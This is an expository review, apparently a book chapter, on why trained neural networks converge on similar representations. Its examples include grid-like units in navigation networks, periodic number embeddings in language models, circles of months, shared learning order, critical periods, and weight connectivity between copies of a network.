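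### Grid cells in networks that navigate

The best-known dispute about whether a task or the researchers' design choices produced a feature concerns grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of many regularly spaced places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells, found in a neighbouring part of the brain, typically fire in only one or a few places. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help an animal with path integration, which means tracking its position by adding up its own movements.

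In 2018, Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, and Banino and colleagues, in a separate paper, reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. If networks that learn only to navigate develop grids, this suggests that animals have grid cells because navigation requires them. However, according to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), the grids that Cueva and Wei found were often square rather than triangular.

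Ben Sorscher and colleagues later obtained triangular grids more reliably. They trained their networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells rather than to report position as a pair of coordinates. Each place cell had a central region of excitation surrounded by a ring of inhibition, a shape the researchers produced by subtracting a wide bell-shaped curve from a narrow one.

*No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022), by Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete, challenged this conclusion. They trained many networks with different settings and found that most learned path integration without developing grid-like units. Whether the grids appeared depended on design choices, above all the shape and width of the simulated place cells. They argued that the earlier researchers had in effect built the grids into their networks through these choices.

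The researchers' choice of place cells largely determines whether a grid appears and how far apart its peaks are. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves of different wavelengths. For a simple bell-shaped place cell, the strongest component is constant across the floor, so it favours no particular spacing. If we subtract a second bell with the same total volume and twice the width, the strongest wavelength is about 6.5 times the width of the narrow bell. For a width of 10 centimetres, the wavelength is about 65 centimetres, which gives a triangular grid with about 75 centimetres between neighbouring peaks. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing.

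Sorscher and colleagues replied that grids appear reliably under the conditions their theory predicts, so the absence of grids elsewhere does not count against it. The theory also explains the triangular pattern. Two equal waves at right angles make a square grid whose values range from −2 to 2. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another can make a triangular grid that ranges from −1.5 to 3. Its high peaks and shallow troughs suit units whose activations, like the firing rates of neurons, cannot be negative.

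The reply is a good answer to the charge that the grids are an accident of arbitrary settings. But it also implies that path integration alone is not enough, because the grids depend on the choice of place cells and on restricting the units to non-negative activations. The choice of place cells is a task demand rather than a learning bias, since it changes what the network must output to achieve a low loss, but this demand comes from the researchers rather than from navigation. The restriction on activations is part of the architecture, so it is a learning bias. The grids would be better evidence about the brain if real place cells had inhibitory surrounds and fields of similar width, but their fields vary in width and a single cell can fire in several places.

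Later models have helped to separate the effects of these causes. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* reports that the need to represent position efficiently can by itself produce triangular grids, but with axes that point in different directions. When networks must also perform path integration, the axes line up, as they do within a group of grid cells in the brain. Path integration may therefore better explain the grids' alignment than their triangular shape.

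These networks usually develop a single group of grid cells with one spacing, whereas the brain has several groups with different spacings. In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others reported that networks could develop several groups when trained on a different objective, without simulated place cells as targets. This makes it less likely that grids depend on one particular choice of place cells, though the researchers still had to choose the objective.

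Grid-like units can also form without path integration. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found them in networks that did tasks unrelated to space and, with suitable training settings, in networks that navigated by vision alone. They took this as evidence that a grid is an effective way to represent many kinds of information. The result could also mean that common architectures and training methods readily produce periodic patterns, whether or not the task benefits from them.

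A trained network may produce a triangular grid with the right alignment using a different circuit from the brain's. In hand-designed models of path integration, cells that respond to both position and direction of movement shift the activity across the grid as the animal moves. According to the 2026 review, nobody has yet reported a trained network that uses this mechanism.

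## Why do language models represent numbers in cycles of 2, 5 and 10?

Language models represent numbers in cycles of 2, 5 and 10 partly because people write in base ten and use round numbers more often than others. These habits alone leave a periodic trace in almost any model's representation of numbers. In some models, a simple test can also identify a number's last digit from its representation. Whether this works depends on much more than how often each number appears. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes by separately changing the training text, architecture, optimiser and tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens).

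### Spikes and probes

A language model stores a list of values, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Llama 3's tokeniser gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so a model that uses it has 1,000 number embeddings that researchers can compare.

Each entry of a number's embedding traces a curve as the number rises from 0 to 999, and a Fourier transform breaks this curve into waves. The period T of a wave is how much the number increases before the wave repeats. A Fourier spike at period T means that the wave with this period has a much higher total strength across all the entries than waves with similar periods. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in several models.

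A linear probe tests something more demanding. It is a simple classifier that tries to work out n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from weighted sums of the embedding's entries. For example, n mod 2 shows whether a number is odd, and n mod 10 is its last digit. Fu and colleagues tested each probe on numbers it had not seen and corrected its accuracy for guessing:

score = (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T)

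A probe that guesses scores 0 per cent and a perfect one scores 100 per cent, so a score of 50 per cent for the last digit means the probe gets 55 per cent of digits right.

A spike does not guarantee a good probe score. Suppose we group N numbers by their remainder and average the embeddings in each group. Fu and colleagues proved that

power at period T and its harmonics ÷ N = variance of the group averages

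The harmonics are the shorter waves that fit a whole number of times into T. If the power is zero, the averages are identical and the probe has nothing to learn from. But high power shows only that the averages differ, and the individual numbers may still overlap.

In a small version of their example, each embedding is a single value:

e(n) = (n mod 2) + B × (n ÷ 2, rounded down)

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
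|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In both rows, the average for odd numbers is 1 higher than the average for even numbers, so the power at period 2 is the same. In both, that power is also higher than at the nearest other period. When B is 0.1, a cut-off of 0.65 separates odd from even perfectly. When B is 1.5, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and no single cut-off classifies more than five of the eight correctly. With 1,000 numbers alternating this way, the best cut-off would classify 50.1 per cent correctly.

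Real embeddings have many entries, so a probe can ignore variation unrelated to the remainder. It fails only when that variation lies largely in the same directions as the periodic signal.

### The spikes are already in the text

Fu and colleagues found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every trained system they examined. The systems included Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and older methods that give each word a fixed embedding (GloVe and FastText). They also found the spikes in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

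The counts are periodic because people favour certain numbers. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) measured how often books in six languages use the numbers from 1 to 99. Larger numbers are generally rarer, but numbers divisible by 10, 5, 3 or 2 are more common than their size predicts. Divisibility by 7 makes no difference. *On Round Numbers* (2010) links part of this pattern to approximation, since people often use round numbers for inexact quantities. A preference for multiples of ten alone could produce all the main spikes, because a curve that peaks at every tenth number contains waves with periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2.

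To test whether the counts are enough, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies. A Transformer trained on this text still developed the spikes, but its probe scores fell to chance. They did not try making all numbers equally common while keeping their contexts, so other regularities in text might also produce spikes.

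This weakens some evidence for universality. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three families and found that their number embeddings matched perfectly on the 63 strongest frequencies. Models that had learned only how common each number is might match almost as well. The paper's probes provide better evidence, because they usually recovered a number's exact value from a model's internal activations with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

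Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found little sign of the wave pattern in the embeddings of one model, OLMo 2 32B. This model still made errors on only 0.05 per cent of sums of two numbers below 500, so accurate addition does not require the pattern in the embeddings.

### What the surrounding text adds

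For their main experiments, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers with about 300 million weights on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They kept the architecture and optimiser fixed and removed different kinds of information from the text. This changed the probe scores but had little effect on the spikes.

| What the network learned from | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
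| Original text, in passages of 1,024 tokens | 85.4% |
| Segments with at most 8 numbers | 77.2% |
| Segments with at most 2 numbers | 53.0% |
| Segments with 1 number | 45.0% |
| Passages of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Passages of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Passages of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random | about 0% |

The swapped numbers keep a realistic order but lose their connection with the surrounding words. The large drop in the score suggests that those words are an important source of information. For instance, round numbers are especially common in approximations. But that would not help distinguish a number ending in 3 from one ending in 7, so other contexts must contribute too.

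The network also learns from other numbers nearby, but this effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers separated the numbers by splitting each passage halfway between neighbouring ones, which also cut off some of the surrounding words. Part of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0 per cent may therefore come from the shorter context.

These networks learned little about remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, but some larger models do represent them. The probe for n mod 3 scored 99.8 per cent on Llama 3 8B. On DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, the probes scored 84.4 per cent for n mod 7 and 92.0 per cent for n mod 9. Models can therefore learn other cycles from ordinary text, although 2, 5 and 10 are the easiest.

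### Same text, different architecture

Fu and colleagues then kept the text fixed and changed the architecture and optimiser. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are linear recurrent networks, which update their internal state by a linear rule. An LSTM is an older recurrent network that updates its state nonlinearly. AdamW is a version of the Adam optimiser, and Muon is a newer alternative.

| Architecture | Last-digit score with Muon | Last-digit score with AdamW |
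|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not tested | near 0% |

The LSTM had a stronger spike at period 10 than the Transformer, but its groups of numbers overlapped because the embeddings within each group varied too much in the directions that mattered for separating them. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number counts, and Fu and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about numbers beyond those counts.

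Recurrence cannot explain the LSTM's poor result, because the linear recurrent networks succeeded. The LSTM was smaller than the other networks and lacked their normalisation, so the comparison in the table does not show why it did poorly. A more controlled experiment gave the LSTM residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. This raised its score to 39 per cent for the last digit and 85 per cent for odd and even.

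The text and the prediction task stayed the same, so this is good evidence of a learning bias, though the bias may not be specific to numbers. Residual connections make deep networks easier to train, and the original LSTM may have learned less from the text. However, reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 did not help, which is some evidence that depth was not the problem.

The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect, and neither optimiser was always better. Word2vec, another method that gives each word a fixed embedding, scored 29.3 per cent on the same text, less than the Transformer achieved from passages of only two tokens. How a network learns therefore affects how much it extracts from the same statistics.

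### Learning from sums alone

Networks can also learn these cycles without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from random weights on only addition problems. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split them into blocks of three. In 123,456 + 700,700, for example, the last blocks sum to 1,156, so the network must output 156 and carry 1 to the next block. Each block of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, much like the problems that led small networks to arrange numbers in circles. These Transformers also used the same embeddings to read numbers and to choose their answers, so training on addition directly shaped the embeddings. With either optimiser, they developed the spikes and reached nearly perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10.

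When every number and answer fitted into one token, no sum had to wrap around. The spikes then varied with the optimiser and seed, and the probes stayed near chance. The two experiments also differed in the size of the numbers, so Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only six-digit addition. The cycles appeared with a tokeniser that used three-digit blocks, but not with one that gave most numbers a single token.

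This helps to explain an earlier result. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token. They found no spikes and concluded that training on ordinary text was crucial. The newer experiments show that training on addition alone can produce spikes if the tokeniser splits the numbers into blocks.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) found a related effect in networks that do arithmetic. Networks that output a three-digit answer as a single token represent all three digits just before the answer begins, while those that output one digit at a time represent only the first digit they must produce. The tokeniser therefore acts as part of the task, because it determines what the network must output at each step.

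The cycles a network learns also depend on the number base. Networks trained on six-digit addition in base 10 had perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 had perfect scores for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, while addition modulo 16 does not split this way. This is only a partial explanation, because in base 16 too, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each of the two numbers is odd, so the network could still have learned a cycle of 2.

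### Circles of months and maps of states

The statistics of text can also explain how models arrange other concepts. In many language models, the months form a circle and years lie along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a symmetry in how often words appear together. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, rather than on which months they are.

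The four seasons show how a circle can arise. Suppose each season has an association of 4 with itself, 1 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite season. Word embeddings roughly reproduce such a table by keeping its strongest patterns. Apart from a constant pattern, the strongest here are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), listed from spring to winter. Multiplying the table by either one gives the same pattern, four times as large. Using the two patterns as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order.

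Karkada and colleagues proved that the same reasoning holds for longer cycles and derived similar results for open sequences such as years. Their predictions matched the internal activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. For the US states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all information about which months appear together and recalculated the word embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, and their links to the months are enough to restore the circle. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August. This is strong evidence for word embeddings, but the evidence for language models is weaker because they did not retrain a language model on altered text.

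Date arithmetic is unlikely to be why Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months. A circle could be useful for calculating dates, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model does not calculate with it. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14 or 114 in most cases, and never a month.

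### Is this convergent evolution?

Fu and colleagues describe both the spikes and the separable remainders as convergent evolution, like the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and octopuses. This is misleading for the spikes, because their main cause is data statistics. The number counts contained the pattern before training began, so the networks did not arrive at it independently. The project page for *Convergent Evolution* describes learning systems as inheriting the periodicity from the text. The pattern is more like the pink of flamingos, which comes from pigments in their food. It is not homology either, since no network received it from another's weights.

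The term "convergent evolution" suits the separable remainders better. A probe cannot find them in the raw counts, so the networks must have constructed them. Networks trained on text built them from the contexts in which numbers appear, with help from their architecture and optimiser. Networks trained on sums built them because the tokeniser turned addition into a task that required remainders. Similar features therefore arose from different causes, and the term does not distinguish between them.

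The networks trained on text still all used the same web pages and tokeniser, and nearly all of them learned numbers written in base ten. The base-15 experiment suggests that the cycles of 2, 5 and 10 come from this notation rather than from arithmetic itself.

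## Do networks learn in a fixed order, as brains grow in a fixed order?

Neural networks trained on the same kind of data usually learn things in much the same order, even with different seeds and architectures. This resembles the conserved order in which mammalian brain structures produce their neurons, which Finlay and Darlington used to explain why the sizes of brain parts increase together across species. But a network's order comes mostly from its data and how it learns, not from an inherited timetable, and what it learns late does not become especially large, as late-forming structures do in larger brains. Networks and brains are more alike in that some things that form early are hard to change later.

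### Why strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the order in which linear networks with two layers of weights learn. For a network learning which attributes go with which living things, the correlations between inputs and correct outputs split into separate components. The strongest might distinguish plants from animals, and a weaker one birds from fish.

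Let s be the strength of one component in the data. The network represents it with a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it, so the strength it has learned so far is u = a × b. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the components do not interfere with one another, gradient descent with small steps gives

rate of change of a = b × (s − u)

rate of change of b = a × (s − u)

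If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the two lines combine into

rate of change of u = 2u × (s − u)

Learning is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s. If u starts at u₀, the time until the network has learned half the component is

time to half = ln(s/u₀ − 1) ÷ 2s

The unit of time depends on the learning rate. The table gives the times for three components that all start at 0.001.

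| Strength in the data, s | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

The network nearly finishes learning the strongest component before it makes much progress on the next. Here, it learns a component 3.3 times faster than one a quarter as strong, and this ratio approaches four as the starting weights get smaller.

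The data determine this order, but they don't fully explain why the network learns the components one after another. With a single layer of weights and the same inputs, the rate of change would be s − u, and every component would be half learned at a time of about 0.69, whatever its strength. The delays arise because each layer's weights change at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights. The sequence therefore depends on both the statistics of the data and a learning bias of networks with more than one layer. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network, but warned that this probably depends on the problem.

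### The same order in different networks

Real image networks also learn in a shared order. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At any point in training, most photographs were classified correctly either by nearly all the copies or by almost none. If the copies had learned independently, then when each was about 60 per cent accurate, about 60 per cent of them would have classified a typical photograph correctly.

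They then scored each photograph by how early the networks learned it. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much less accurate network. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

Hacohen and colleagues tested whether the photographs have a natural order of difficulty that any method would follow. They trained AdaBoost, which builds up a classifier by adding simple ones, on a smaller set of pictures, and its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the networks. Networks also do not learn all data in a common order. When the researchers gave photographs random labels, the networks memorised them in different orders, and the shared order largely disappeared for artificial striped patches.

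The equation for linear networks suggests a reason. If several components are equally strong, the starting weights determine which is learned first. With s = 1, a component that starts at 0.01 instead of 0.001 is half learned at time 2.30 instead of 3.45. Ordinary photographs presumably contain some patterns that are much stronger than others, so small chance differences in the starting weights matter less.

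The results for grammar are similar. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested language models during training on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "The groups buy" against "The groups dislike". Models with different seeds did well on the same contrasts at the same stage. Results for two sizes of GPT-2 had a correlation above 0.9 when the models were compared at equal skill in predicting text. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the seed, although the difference shrank as training went on. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words did not follow the same course, even with the same text. As with the photographs, the shared order seems to depend on both the data and something neural networks have in common.

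That common factor also appears outside Transformers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared Transformers with Mamba and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. In all three, predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of two-word sequences, and then of longer ones. From training step 80 onwards, the probabilities that the models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher across both seeds and architectures. This learning order is unsurprising, because a few pages of text are enough to estimate how common "the" is, but a particular five-word sequence may occur only once in millions of words.

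### Shared stages, different answers

Networks can improve in a common order on average and still differ in many ways. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia model. Performance generally began to improve around step 1,000, and the models acquired most of their linguistic information by step 10,000. Only two runs, both of the largest size, departed clearly from the usual course. Yet models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

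Some of the shared timing also comes from how the researchers set up training. All the runs raised and then lowered the learning rate on the same schedule, and the models' representations changed fastest at about step 2,000, close to the rate's peak. These runs are therefore better evidence that networks learn things in the same order than that they learn them at naturally fixed times.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different families, with up to 13 billion weights, learn skills in a similar order. They recorded when each model first passed 80 per cent accuracy on tasks ranging from copying a word to arithmetic with several steps. The models learned copying early and reasoning late. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64.

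Some tasks combined two others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models did not learn the combined task before either of its parts. This is weaker evidence than it appears that networks build skills out of earlier ones. A model that independently gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time gets both right only 72 per cent of the time, so it passes the 80 per cent mark on the parts first whether or not it reuses them. Agreement between models also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best performance. The models seem to share an order of difficulty, but they need not form the same internal structures in the same sequence.

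### Watching features form

Researchers can look for that sequence with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for several stages of training. Each feature has a separate vector at each stage, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 stages of two Pythia models in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. Some features already existed in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted. Another language model rated the complexity of a sample of 100 features. The more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

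The clearest sequence involved induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Features that record the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because the Transformer's induction circuit uses information about previous tokens. However, van der Wal and colleagues cite work that places induction circuits in Pythia models at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, so the late features may refine a circuit that was already working.

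Features that a network learns early in training can be temporary. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed features that help three language models make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia, one early feature responded to the fragment "ans", as in "vans". Its influence on the task declined during training, while a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", became important later. Bayazit and colleagues found that detectors for particular tokens gradually gave way to more abstract ones.

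### Does early structure become hard to change?

The philosopher William Wimsatt used the term "generative entrenchment" for cases where an early structure is hard to change because much of what forms later depends on it. In an embryo, a change to an early step usually disrupts many later ones, so animals with the change rarely survive. Generative entrenchment combines the two explanations of shared structure, because development makes the early step important and selection removes variants that alter it.

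Trained networks differ from brains in that gradient descent can adjust an early feature and everything that depends on it in the same step. Dependence alone therefore does not guarantee that the feature will be preserved, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract by blurring a network's training pictures, then trained it on clear ones for 160 more passes through the data. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the network's final error rate was much higher, up to three times normal. A 40-pass period of blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, and almost none late in training. Kittens with one eye covered show a similar pattern.

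Turning the pictures upside down or swapping the labels did no lasting damage. Entrenchment can explain this, because edge detectors that cover all orientations still work on inverted pictures, and new labels require changes mainly in the last layer, which no other layer depends on. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. A network can learn very little from noise, but it can learn enough from blurred pictures to develop features that don't suit sharp ones.

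Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the outputs depended on the weights in each layer. Normally they depended most on the middle layers. After a long period of training on blurred pictures, they depended most on the top layer, and this hardly changed when the network was trained on clear pictures again.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks have critical periods too, and that these depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two eyes receive the same signal, and that the network adds their contributions, u₁ and u₂, to reach a target of 1. Extending the earlier equation gives

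rate of change of u₁ = 2u₁ × (1 − u₁ − u₂)

rate of change of u₂ = 2u₂ × (1 − u₁ − u₂)

While both eyes are open, their contributions grow by the same percentage at any moment, so the ratio between them never changes. If both start at 0.001, each ends at 0.5. If we cover the first eye until the second has reached 0.5, the ratio becomes 500 to 1, and the first eye ends at only 0.002. More training doesn't help, because the network already gives the right answer with both eyes open and has no error left to correct. The early disadvantage is much worse in a deep network than in one with a single layer of weights, where both contributions would grow by the same amount instead of the same percentage and the first eye would recover to about 0.25.

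The damage that early blur does to image networks is less permanent than it first appeared. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with a learning rate that fell by 3 per cent after each pass through the training data. After 140 passes, the rate is 1.4 per cent of its original value, so a network that first sees clear pictures then must learn from them in very small steps. When Pawlak restored the original rate as the blur ended, nearly all the lasting damage disappeared.

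Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate cannot be the whole explanation. Pawlak suggests that a constant rate may also be too low for the network to escape its early structure. If so, that structure resists only small changes, and large steps can remove it, though perhaps by rebuilding much of the network.

### Grammar and a rival strategy

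*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of an early structure in a language model. Naomi Saphra, a co-author, had previously argued for interventions of this kind. The team trained BERT, a Transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, some of its attention components abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Its scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards.

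Chen and colleagues tested whether the attention pattern mattered by adding a penalty for it to the loss. When the penalty lasted throughout training, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. This is good evidence that BERT normally needs the pattern to acquire them, but the experiment does not test entrenchment, because the penalty was still active when they measured the result.

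Removing the penalty partway through is a better test. Suppressing the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model, although the advantage was no longer significant after much longer training. At about 6,000 steps, a model under the penalty began to rely on some other strategy. If the penalty continued past this point, the model performed worse, and the grammatical pattern remained blocked long after the penalty ended. The other strategy seems to have become entrenched, and Pawlak's result doesn't show whether a higher learning rate would have dislodged it.

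Early training can also have lasting effects that are hard to predict from its content. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes language models that learned an artificial language of matching brackets before ordinary text. This raised their average score on later tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points across three seeds. The effect on grammar scores ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, although practice with nested brackets might be expected to help with grammar in particular.

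### Late does not equal large

Brain structures that finish making neurons late tend to take up a larger share of larger brains. Neural networks have no established equivalent, and the closest evidence suggests the opposite pattern.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned the easy property almost at once and the hard one much later, but eventually output both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Representation biases* that the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5 per cent.

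The researchers taught some networks the hard property first, to separate the effect of timing from that of difficulty. The gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated, so being learned early explains only part of its advantage. Another part arises because a network can compute the hard property in several ways, which spreads it over more directions. The bias appeared in several architectures, although some combinations of task, architecture and optimiser weakened or reversed it.

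Variance in a layer is not the same thing as the volume of a brain region, so this is a loose comparison. The equation for linear networks allows a closer one. Taking logarithms of the time to half gives

log(time) = learning-rate term + component term

This has the same form as Finlay and Darlington's equation for the timing of neurogenesis. Halving the learning rate doubles the time the network takes to learn each component, just as a slower schedule in a species lengthens the time from the end of the first week to every event in the same proportion.

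A longer schedule affects embryos and networks differently. In an embryo, a late structure gains more rounds of cell division than an early one, whereas a network normally has all its units before training starts. In the earlier example, extending training from 2 to 4 units of time takes the weakest component from 5 to 75 per cent learned, while the strongest was already complete. The weakest component gains most from the extra time, but in this simple case it can never exceed its strength in the data, and it was learned late because that strength was low.

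The order also has a different origin in networks than in brains. Placental mammals make nearly all their cortical neurons before birth, so what they later see cannot determine the order in which those neurons form. A network that starts from random weights inherits no such timetable. Its designers choose its architecture and learning-rate schedule, and the order in which it learns forms again in each training run as these interact with the data.

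Simulated evolution can change the order in which networks learn. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) bred small networks for how well they performed after some training. Each offspring received a randomly altered copy of its parent's weights from before training, so it inherited nothing the parent had learned. The task was to associate living things with their attributes. Ordinary networks first separated plants from animals and only later made finer distinctions, such as birds from fish. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks needed 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597, and they no longer learned the broad categories first. Every generation faced the same task, which is much easier to prepare for than an animal's life. Even so, the experiment shows that inherited starting weights can override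 the order the data would otherwise produce.

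## What changes when models have no common ancestor, and when they have one?

If two networks that started from different random weights share a feature, they cannot have inherited it from a common ancestor. The feature arose separately in each, so it is not homologous in the strict sense. But if two models started from the same trained network, both may have kept a feature that it already had. A feature found in a hundred models may therefore have arisen a hundred times or only once.

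### Shared ingredients without shared weights

Networks without a common ancestor may still run on the same code, use the same architecture and tokeniser, and learn from the same web pages. Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones, a practice called distillation. Two models distilled from the same teacher may pick up the same behaviours, although neither receives any of its weights.

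The closest biological parallel is deep homology, which Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll set out in a 2009 review. Organs in distantly related animals can evolve separately and still rely on genes that the animals inherited from a common ancestor. A fly's eye has hundreds of small lenses and a mouse's eye has one, and their common ancestor probably had neither kind. Yet to develop, both eyes need a version of the gene Pax6, which the two animals inherited from that ancestor. In 1995 Walter Gehring's team switched on the mouse gene in parts of a fly that do not normally grow eyes, and fly eyes formed there.

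Architecture and code are the closest counterparts to such genes, because researchers copy them from earlier networks. Web text is more like a shared environment. A teacher model's outputs are harder to classify, because they are training data but also carry information about one particular network.

Deep homology also limits what we can conclude from repeated origins. Flies and mice both use Pax6 in eye development, but this is weak evidence that every eye must use it, because both inherited the gene from a common ancestor. Similarly, if a hundred separately trained networks share a feature but all use the same tokeniser, they provide no evidence about whether the feature would form with a different tokeniser.

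### Copying a network partway through training

To find out how far a network's early weights determine where training ends, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied image networks at various points in their training. They trained two copies to the end, showing them the pictures in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then mixed the weights of the finished copies:

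mixed weights = α × (weights of copy 1) + (1 − α) × (weights of copy 2)

Frankle and colleagues tested 30 values of α between 0 and 1. If the error stays low for all of them, a straight line through low-loss networks joins the two copies. They counted copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line.

| Network | Pictures | Copies stay connected if they split after |
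|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When copies of the four larger networks split at the very start, the mixed networks did no better than random guessing. Identical random weights therefore did not settle which low-loss region the copies would reach, but a fairly short period of shared training did. Having less time to drift apart does not explain why the copies that shared this training stayed connected, because training them for the full length after the split made no difference in the two networks where the researchers checked this.

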